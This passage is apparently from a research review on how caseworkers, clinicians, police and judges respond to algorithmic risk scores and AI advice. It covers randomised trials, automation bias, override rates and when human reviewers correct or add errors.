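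The evidence on fairness is weaker. The estimated gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others shrank by 50 to 80 percent, but the estimates are so imprecise that the true change could be zero. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to an error in how they used a statistical command. Without the tool, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, but with it they investigated both groups at about the same rate. This is encouraging, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

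The most surprising result is that teams with the tool did not investigate more families, or even more of the high-scoring ones, as the scores seemed to suggest they should. They investigated different families. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when teams had the tool, and on 6 percent when they did not. Later hospital records also showed somewhat less harm to children whose cases the teams closed when they had the tool.

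The meeting notes may help explain how this happened. Teams with a score wrote more often about siblings and custody, and about what was new or urgent. The benefits were also concentrated in harder cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, which left more time for the current allegation. But they can't rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have prompted the teams to think about history.

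### How would the algorithm have done alone?

The trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decisions, partly because the law requires some investigations regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills created a hypothetical one from the control group. They assumed the algorithm would select the 30 percent of these children with the highest risk scores for investigation, the same share that workers investigated. They then had to assign every child an outcome.

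| Workers' actual decision | Algorithm's imagined decision | Outcome assigned to the child |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | What actually happened |
| Close | Close | What actually happened |
| Investigate | Close | What actually happened, assuming that the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| Close | Investigate | What actually happened, minus an assumed benefit from the visit |

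Suppose workers closed a call about a girl whose later hospital visits put her at 1.2 on the harm index, but the algorithm would have sent an investigator. If an investigator's visit reduces harm by 0.5, the exercise assigns her a score of 0.7. Nobody knows how much a visit really reduces harm, so Grimon and Mills repeated the calculation with a range of values. They never let the result fall below the score of a child with no relevant hospital visits.

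For the benefits they consider realistic, children did better when workers had the tool than in this imagined version, but the difference was not statistically significant. The assumption in the table's third row favours the algorithm, because some children workers chose to visit would presumably have come to harm without a visit, so the true advantage of keeping workers involved could be larger. Even so, the abstract's claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation is stronger than this result supports.

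The imagined algorithm is also a weak comparison. It uses no information from the current call, so it could close a clear allegation of sexual abuse because the family had no history with the agency. The workers' advantage over it shows the value of listening to the caller, but not how they would compare with software that could also use the caller's account.

Grimon and Mills also examined whether the county should have required an investigation for the very highest scores. In the control group, where workers could not see the score, children who scored 20 but were not investigated went on to suffer far more harm than average, so such a rule might have helped. When workers could see the score, the children with a 20 whom they did not investigate fared much better, and the rule would have added little. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the algorithm alone would have investigated more Hispanic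 and low-income children than workers did without it. This estimate assumes only that the algorithm would pick the highest scores, and it doesn't depend on how much an investigation helps.

### What workers say about the score

Notes and statistics show only indirectly how workers weigh a score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied workers' conversations directly, using transcripts of 41 meetings recorded in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. The teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment and could see a score for a randomly chosen subset.

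Workers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment, and the researchers found no case in which anybody questioned one. They found scores in the middle of the scale of little use, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a score conflicted with the team's judgment, workers usually explained why the software must have gone wrong and kept their decision. A high score changed the outcome only twice. In one of these cases, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, but took the uncertainty about the child's cuts more seriously because of a score of 16.

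Some of the workers' reasons for rejecting scores were good. The model did not use information from the current report, and a worker could see that old allegations against a biological father mattered less if the child now spent her nights at her stepfather's house. Other reasons were guesses. Workers often assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised a score, but the Douglas County model did not use those records. Some workers admitted they had not read the training materials.

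Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between scores and decisions. We can't tell from this whether the workers were right, because the study did not follow the children afterwards. A team explaining away a score of 19 sounds much the same whether the score is misleading or accurate. The workers also knew that researchers were recording them, which may have affected what they said.

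The tool may still have been useful. In the Colorado trial, too, scores barely affected which risk levels workers investigated, yet children's outcomes seem to have improved. The timing of the score may matter. Teams in the trial saw it before they deliberated, while those in Douglas County were told to reach an initial view first. By then, a score could do little except confirm their view or start an argument.

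*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) suggests that any influence a score has may fade. It examined a large county in the western United States that introduced a tool in December 2021. For technical reasons, morning teams could see the score and afternoon teams could not. It found that the tool modestly reduced investigations of low-risk families but not of high-risk ones. The effect weakened over time even though workers consulted the tool more often.

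These results deserve less weight than those of the randomised trial. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare the change in morning decisions after the launch with the change in afternoon decisions. But according to the limitations section, the timestamps were too unreliable to separate morning from afternoon sessions throughout the period, so the study could not use this design. Morning and afternoon teams also received somewhat different cases, so the tool may not explain the differences in their decisions.

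Haim and Vaithianathan also found that a policy based on the score would have predicted later removals better than the workers' decisions did. This is weak evidence against discretion, because the model was built to predict removals, while the workers had to decide whether the current allegation met the legal standard for an investigation.

### Which errors could they catch?

Caseworkers most clearly succeeded in catching mistakes when a score was too low because of something they could look up. When the Allegheny software counted four earlier reports as zero, the reports were still in the county's records, and the worker had also heard the caller. She could use facts that no model had, too, such as who was now looking after the child. The Colorado trial suggests that a score can even help workers use such facts.

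Scores that were too high were harder to correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues found this somewhat surprising and do not explain it, but the workers' position suggests a reason. A worker who finds four missing reports has something to act on, while one who finds nothing alarming must decide that nothing is wrong and answer for that decision if a child is later hurt. Haim and Vaithianathan note that a missed case can end in a death, followed by bad publicity and political pressure. A needless visit to a family is unlikely to get news coverage.

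None of these studies shows workers catching a fault in a model's weights or target. The Douglas County teams suspected that their tool gave too much weight to history, and they may have been right, but they had no way to check. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Allegheny's call workers made recommendations but did not learn what happened to the families afterward. Without that information, a worker cannot find out whether she tends to be right when she disagrees with the software.

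The workers apparently didn't discover the glitch either, although they made up for it in many individual cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have detected it if the screen had listed the inputs to each score. But they add that such a list could also have made detection less likely, by persuading workers that they no longer needed to open the records.

The Allegheny workers also had the advantage of having learned to screen calls before there was a score, so they knew how to read a family's records for themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test whether people hired after the score was introduced in August 2016 would do as well. Turnover in child protection is high, so ten years later many of the county's call workers have probably never done the job without a score.

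## How readily do people defer to a machine's advice?

Allegheny's call workers made up for many faulty scores, but in other jobs people have followed wrong advice even when they could see evidence against it. A worker who agrees with a score hasn't necessarily deferred to it, because she might have reached the same conclusion alone. To measure deference, researchers therefore plant wrong advice or compare people who receive a recommendation with similar people who don't.

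### Why people follow wrong advice

People defer to machines partly because they check less when a machine seems to be checking for them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some participants had only the instruments, which were always right. Others also had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The group with the computer did worse at monitoring. They missed problems that it failed to announce (omission errors) and carried out wrong recommendations that the instruments contradicted (commission errors). *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes their conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information".

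In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed the research that followed and gave attention the central role in explaining why people defer to machines. People with several tasks attend to the ones that no machine is handling. Parasuraman and Manzey found this in experts as well as beginners.

Checking a tool's advice less often can be sensible. If the tool is wrong once in 200 cases and each check takes ten minutes, a worker spends about 33 hours finding one error. If she checks less and misses the error, she will look careless, even though a supervisor with a queue of calls might well have told her to stop checking.

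A number can also distort the judgment of someone who does check. Suppose a call worker would have put a family's risk at 8 out of 20. She sees a score of 16, reads the whole file, and settles on 12 because she started from the score and adjusted downwards. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it happens even with meaningless numbers. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a 9 chose about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a 3.

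A score also draws attention to whatever it measures. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Distort Human Decision-Making in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes an online experiment with 2,140 laypeople. When participants decided which defendants to detain before trial, seeing a risk assessment made them more sensitive to differences in risk. When they decided on government loans, it made them more cautious, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 percent. Even an accurate score can have this effect. A call worker who sees a score of 18 may estimate the danger to a child correctly and still give too little thought to what an investigation does to a family.

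Time pressure can also keep workers from checking advice when they want to. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research in which people skipped independent checks more often when they had a lot on their minds. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people also defer more when an output is harder to confirm for themselves.

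People may also follow advice they privately doubt because it protects them from blame. A worker who follows an "investigate" label and finds a safe family can cite the label as her reason, but if she overrides it and the child is later injured, she has to explain the decision herself. More training in spotting errors would not remove this pressure, because she may have spotted the error already. Most experiments leave the pressure out, since nobody blames a volunteer for misjudging a fictional case, so they may understate how often people defer at work.

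### Wrong advice in medicine

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out a randomised trial of whether physicians would follow a language model's mistakes. They reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with ordinary medical resources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

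The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 20. The top-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of the first group's cases and 76.1 percent of the second group's. Since the advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice the average. Using ChatGPT was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of physicians in each group consulted it.

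Not all of this loss was necessarily deference, because the trial had no group working without AI. Suppose a physician would score 78 by herself and 88 with correct advice. If she recognises wrong advice and ignores it, she still scores 78. The 10-point difference would be counted as harm from the errors, although they never misled her. Other experiments suggest that wrong advice does mislead people, though. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect recommendations reduced participants' accuracy to significantly below their level without AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews another experiment, in which Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased recommendations also reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy.

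A machine's advice can have a very large effect on people's judgments. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which helped establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

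A trial of AI-assisted lung pathology found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) counted 5,264 readings in which pathologists had a model's prediction, which was wrong in 120. Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error, or one for every ten wrong predictions. Part of the contrast comes from definitions, since Dratsch and colleagues counted every incorrect rating after a wrong suggestion, including any that the radiologist would have got wrong alone. But the comparison also suggests that a dramatic result from one experiment doesn't show how often doctors defer in general.

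Evidence from ordinary practice falls between the two. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent the patient received unnecessary drugs.

### Faces in a London crowd

Police officers in London had to judge a machine's output quickly when the Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition. The system compares passers-by with a watchlist of photographs and alerts officers to possible matches. Fussey and Murray (2019) evaluated six of the trial deployments in their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. Of the 42 matches the researchers could analyse, officers judged 26 credible. The officers lost four of these people in the crowd and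 stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that 14 of the 22 were not the person on the watchlist.

The officers had rejected 16 of the software's matches, yet nearly two-thirds of the people they stopped had been misidentified. Comparing a stranger's face with a photograph is hard, and an officer has only a few seconds before the person walks away. These figures come from an early trial and don't show how accurate the force's current system is, but they show that a reviewer can exercise judgment and still accept a machine's matches far too often.

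### Fair and discriminatory recommendations

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice. About 1,400 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI programmed to be fair, and others from a generic AI that discriminated. Participants followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whichever AI it came from.

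The European Commission's summary concludes that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. Participants' choices showed less gender bias with the fair AI, although their own biases still affected those choices. Later interviews pointed to a need for guidance on overriding the AI and showed that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer who can recognise an unfair recommendation may therefore not want to override it.

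But 55 percent is not obviously a high rate of deference. If each decision was a choice between two candidates, someone who ignored the advice would still match it about half the time. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's own account of the project, described participants as having "largely ignored" the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow either AI. Both descriptions can be true. The experiment is good evidence that reviewers failed to filter out discriminatory advice, but much weaker evidence that they trusted it.

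### Lenient recommendations in Kentucky

Experiments rarely separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of a recommendation based on it. Albright (2025) separates the two in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, using about 131,000 bail decisions made in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013.

After an arrest, a court officer calculated the defendant's risk of missing court or committing another offence before trial. The officer added up points for facts such as a pending case (7 points) or no verified means of support (1 point). A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high. The officer then phoned a judge, who could hear the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes whether the defendant had to pay money to leave jail.

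In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. It gave no recommendation for those at high risk and did not change how officers calculated the points. About 90 percent of defendants fell into the low and moderate groups, but judges had been releasing only about a third of defendants without money bail. The legislature evidently wanted judges to be more lenient.

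After the recommendation was introduced, the share of lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants, an increase of about half from a base of 31 percent. If the recommendation affected judges only by telling them about risk, it should not have changed the decisions of those who already heard the risk level.

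Albright then looked at defendants close to the threshold, such as one with 13 points and another who has 14 because he cannot verify his means of support. They pose almost the same risk, but after the law only the defendant with 13 points came with a recommendation for leniency. Defendants just below the threshold were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail than those just above it after the law. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because judges responded to the risk label and to other differences between the groups, such as prior felony convictions. The recommendation may have added the remaining 6.2 percentage points.

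The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had previously been optional, and this complicates the estimate. Albright used the line between low and moderate risk to estimate how often judges had already been hearing the level. The law recommended leniency on both sides of that line, so only the label changed there. Crossing the line made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points afterwards. If the label matters only when a judge hears it, the ratio suggests that judges had heard it in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 percent, the effect of the recommendation itself is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Just above the threshold, 16 percent of defendants received lenient bail, so the recommendation increased leniency in marginal cases by 30 to 40 percent.

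Albright also examined people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could tell without software that these people were low risk, but the rate of lenient bail for them still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face for mistakes. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 10 percent chance of missing court or offending again, and she rates the blame she would receive if he did at 100. The expected blame from leniency is 10 (0.10 × 100). If she rates the downsides of requiring money at 8, she requires it. Once the legislature recommends leniency, it shares the blame, and her part falls to, say, 70. The expected blame is now 7, so she releases him without requiring money, even though she still thinks the risk is 10 percent.

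The pattern fits this account, but Albright could not measure how much blame judges expected. The recommendation also came from an elected legislature, and some judges may have accepted the legislature's right to decide how much risk was tolerable. Others may have disliked having to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Nothing shows that the recommendation was wrong in these cases, so none of this is automation bias. But judges' freedom to ignore the recommendation is a poor reason to treat the choice of threshold as harmless, because officials who move the threshold will still change decisions.

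### What an override rate can show

The override rate is a convenient measure of deference because agencies often know how many recommendations their staff reject. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that someone who has reported a violent partner will suffer further violence. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the system's risk level in about 95 percent of cases. Until 2019, Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could receive. Jędrzej Niklas reported in *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019) that clerks questioned fewer than 1 in 100 of its decisions. The clerks cited lack of time, fear of their supervisors and a belief that the process was objective.

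| System | Person deciding | Share of recommendations not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling of the unemployed, Poland | Job-centre clerk | Under 1 percent |
| VioGén, Spain | Police officer | About 5 percent |
| "Mandatory" label, Allegheny County | Call worker, with a supervisor's approval | 34 percent |
| Lenient bail recommendation, Kentucky | Judge | About 54 percent, calculated from Albright's estimates |

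The Polish clerks' own explanations suggest that many of them did defer, which the percentage alone would not have shown. An office might reject 3 percent of recommendations because its clerks read every file and find the software usually right, or because they approve everything unless a claimant complains. Officials who answer the system's questions can also influence its output before they see it, for example by describing a threat as more serious, and the records will then show no override.

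A high rate of rejection can be just as misleading. Kentucky's judges rejected more than half of the recommendations for leniency, yet the recommendations changed many decisions. Frequent disagreement was almost inevitable because the legislature had set its threshold at 14 points, while Albright calculates that about 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

Judging that a reviewer deferred wrongly also requires knowing what the right decision was. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is difficult when the question is fairness and not only accuracy. The company that sells a hiring tool and the manager who oversees it may define fairness differently. If the manager accepts a ranking that the company considers fair, an auditor must decide whose definition to use before calling her biased.

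### When people discount the advice

Some people defer too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They seemed to lose confidence more quickly in a model than in a human who made similar mistakes.

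Public officials don't necessarily trust an algorithm more than they trust a colleague. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two with citizens (605 and 904 participants) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a hypothetical personnel decision after receiving a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

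This result only compares a machine's advice with a human's, so participants may still have given both too much weight. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found it among citizens in the second experiment but not among the civil servants. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful. If so, an official's willingness to accept a prejudiced recommendation may depend partly on recent news.

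Training may reduce deference to a machine's advice without reducing aversion to it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

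In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, and the public 9.0 percent. Among rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. Information about testing made almost no difference to the public.

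Military education is a plausible explanation for the gap in deference, but not the only one. Cadets were better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right compared with 52 percent for the public, though the gap remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this. But they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had made AI's mistakes much more familiar.

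Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate aversion, because they count any failure to switch after correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have been confident in their first answer. A bigger problem is that the analysis seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed, which is not aversion. The paper describes the analysis as covering only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But if 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and 44 percent of those rounds came with AI advice, there would be about 520 rounds with advice, including those where the AI agreed with the first answer. The analysis includes 516.

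*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) provides better evidence that distrust of correct advice and trust in incorrect advice can change separately. Physicians distrusted 53 percent of the correct outputs from a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, but only 5 percent of those from an agentic system, which can carry out several steps on its own. They trusted incorrect outputs at similar rates, 27 percent for the reasoning model and 24 percent for the agentic system. These figures measure how far physicians intended to rely on an output, not what they did with patients. Still, an agency that persuades its staff to accept more good advice should not assume that they will also reject more bad advice.

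### Who defers, and when

More experienced people usually defer less to a machine's wrong advice. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners, but they still incorrectly rated more than half of the mammograms that came with one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of decisions in breast imaging, found that more advanced trainees had less than a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias that less advanced trainees had. The study included only 20 trainees, so the size of that difference is very uncertain.

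By contrast, people defer more when a system is reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An agency that improves its model may therefore leave its staff less prepared for the errors that remain. The improvement can still be worthwhile. If a model's errors fall from 100 a year to 10, and staff who used to catch half of them now catch none, 10 errors get through instead of 50, even though the staff have become a weaker safeguard.

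The timing of advice can also matter. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians working on cases of hormonal disorders rarely changed a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one. They were more susceptible when the AI's output came early and with little help in interpreting it. Giving advice later may therefore protect people from wrong suggestions, but it can also leave the advice with little influence, good or bad, as in Douglas County.

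People are more likely to follow advice that appears to have evidence behind it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' answers before and after they saw a language model's response. Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When the response had a citation that supported it, physicians adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without one. But they resisted incorrect advice only 35 percent of the time when it had such a citation, compared with 92 percent without one. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so answers with good sources may have differed in other ways.

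## When people overrule the machine, are they usually right?

Suppose a decision has only two options, so that reversing a wrong recommendation always makes it right. The model errs in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer reverses a share *c* of its errors and a share *f* of its correct outputs. The net number of errors she removes per case is then:

*ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*

If a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the errors fixes 50. If she also reverses 6 percent of the 900 correct outputs, she creates 54 new errors, and the agency would do slightly better without her. If she reverses only 2 percent, she creates 18 new errors and reduces the total by 32. She breaks even when *f* = *ec* / (1 − *e*), where *f* is the share of correct outputs she reverses, *e* is the model's error rate, and *c* is the share of errors she catches. Here, that is about 5.6 percent.

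| Model's error rate | Share of correct outputs reversed | Errors fixed | Errors created | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 50 | 54 | −4 |
| 10% | 2% | 50 | 18 | 32 |
| 2% | 2% | 10 | About 20 | About −10 |

In the last row, the agency has bought a better model and kept the same reviewer. She still catches half of the errors and wrongly reverses only 2 percent of the correct outputs, but she now creates more errors than she fixes because the new model makes so few. A reviewer who reverses 5 percent of the original model's outputs at random does even worse, fixing 5 errors and creating 45.

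The formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. Suppose a call worker sends investigators to 100 families against the software's advice and finds a child in danger in 30 of them. The other 70 visits were needless, but if missing a child in danger is five times as bad as a needless visit, she has prevented 150 units of harm and caused 70. No one can judge her overrides without first choosing that ratio.

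### Selective labels in bail

Selective labels make it hard to apply this arithmetic to bail. If a judge jails a man whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court.

Researchers can't use released defendants with the same score to work out what a jailed defendant would have done if released, because the judge had some reason for jailing him and not the others. He was riskier than they were if that reason was good, but he may have been safer if it was bad.

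Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges receive an algorithm's risk scores and recommendations. They could not observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Depending on how many of those defendants would have offended, from none to all, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

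Their method has two parts. The first compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the researchers imagine the algorithm releasing the 80 with the lowest scores, and compare the two groups' rates of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. A judge who ranks defendants by risk as the algorithm does, and overrides it only because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, releases the same people and gets the same result. The comparison therefore tests how well she ranks defendants, regardless of how lenient she is.

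The algorithm's 80 will include some people the judge jailed, so the second part is to estimate how they would have behaved if released. About 60 judges worked the court's shifts in rotation, so it was close to random whether a defendant arrested at a given time came before a strict judge or a lenient one. Angelova and colleagues took all defendants with scores below a cutoff and measured how misconduct among those released varied with the judges' release rates. They then extended this trend to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate how the whole group would have behaved if judges had jailed nobody.

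### Sixty-two judges

The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended jail in about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode 54 percent of those recommendations and 12 percent of the recommendations to release.

On average, the misconduct rate among the people judges released was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 percent) higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. After allowing for luck, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69 percent did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The 10 percent who did better than the algorithm amount to about six judges.

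When Angelova and colleagues published the paper in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, its abstract still gave the figures of 90 and 10 percent and described most judges' overrides as no better than random.

The comparison with random choice is the less certain of these results. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, of whom 15.9 percent went on to commit misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if judges had released everybody. If both figures are right, only about 9 percent of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so judges jailed people who were much safer than those they let go. That is possible, but it depends heavily on the 14.7 percent estimate, which has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were two points higher, about 21 percent of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct,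 and the judges as a whole would have done better than chance.

The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable because it needs less guesswork. No judge released everyone, but some released nearly everyone with a low score, so their records show how low-scoring defendants behave when released. Angelova and colleagues also extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge, then considered the best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

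These judges also exercised their discretion with little information. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted under five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the judge typically asked the defendant no questions. The results show that most of these judges could not improve on the algorithm by reading a report. Questioning the defendant might have helped them decide better, or it might have given them more ways to be misled.

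### What the better judges did

Angelova and colleagues classed a judge as more skilled if the estimated chance that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent, and as less skilled otherwise. This cutoff is loose, so some of the more skilled judges may have done worse than the algorithm. As a group, though, they reduced misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, while the less skilled judges increased it by 3.5 points. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, so the difference was not just luck.

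The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar in the data. Experience, party, gender and race did not predict which group a judge was in. Police work was the only background that did, and former officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The groups seemed to differ in how they used private information, such as details in the report that the algorithm ignored. The less skilled judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They gave too little weight to warnings from the court's pretrial officers, such as a report that a defendant had threatened a witness, although these warnings did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, those in the better group placed more weight on mental health, addiction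 and money, and less on race.

The better judges were also 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment or similar measures, and 10 points less likely to demand money. Their results may be partly due to these conditions rather than to better prediction. If treatment keeps a defendant out of trouble, a judge who orders it, which the algorithm could not do, gets a lower misconduct rate without having picked safer people to release.

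Less skilled judges were also more easily swayed by unrelated cases. Angelova and colleagues studied how judges' decisions changed after they heard the case of someone arrested for a killing or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the next defendants had no connection to the case. Over the following four shifts, less skilled judges cut their release rate by an average of 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Most of the additional people detained were considered low risk by the algorithm, and misconduct among those released did not detectably fall.

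Elections affect overrides too. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report that judges facing re-election became much more likely to accept recommendations to jail high-risk defendants shortly before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. Elections don't change what judges know about defendants, so this suggests that the judges' usual overrides of these recommendations weren't based on such knowledge.

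### A trial where the judge did better

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported a result more favourable to judges in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They ran a randomised trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying a deposit. They randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw a recommendation derived from Arnold Ventures' Public Safety Assessment.

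| | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30% | 24% |

Randomisation offers another way around selective labels. Because chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, about the same share of defendants in both groups would behave well if released on a signature bond. Suppose the groups are the same size, and 600 people in the first receive a signature bond and behave well, but only 590 in the second do. The judge must then have demanded cash from about 10 more people in the second group who would have behaved well without it. Researchers can work this out without identifying those people.

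In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. They also estimated what would have happened if the county had always followed the tool. Since no defendants were in that position, the data give only a range of possible answers, but the range was narrow enough to be useful. Following the tool would have produced more errors than the judge made, both for missed court dates and for new violent crime. It would have meant requiring cash from too many people who would have behaved well without it.

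This seems to contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city, but the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and compared how well the judges and the algorithm ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with the tool's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail much more often than the judge did. When most people would behave well if released, a stricter rule will usually make more mistakes, even if it ranks people well. Some of the tool's poor performance may therefore come from the threshold officials chose.

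Judges can therefore be right to override a tool even if they know nothing special about the defendants. If a tool is too strict, a judge who releases more people across the board will correct many of its errors. This benefits those defendants, but the county could achieve much of the same effect by changing the threshold, without relying on each judge to notice the problem.

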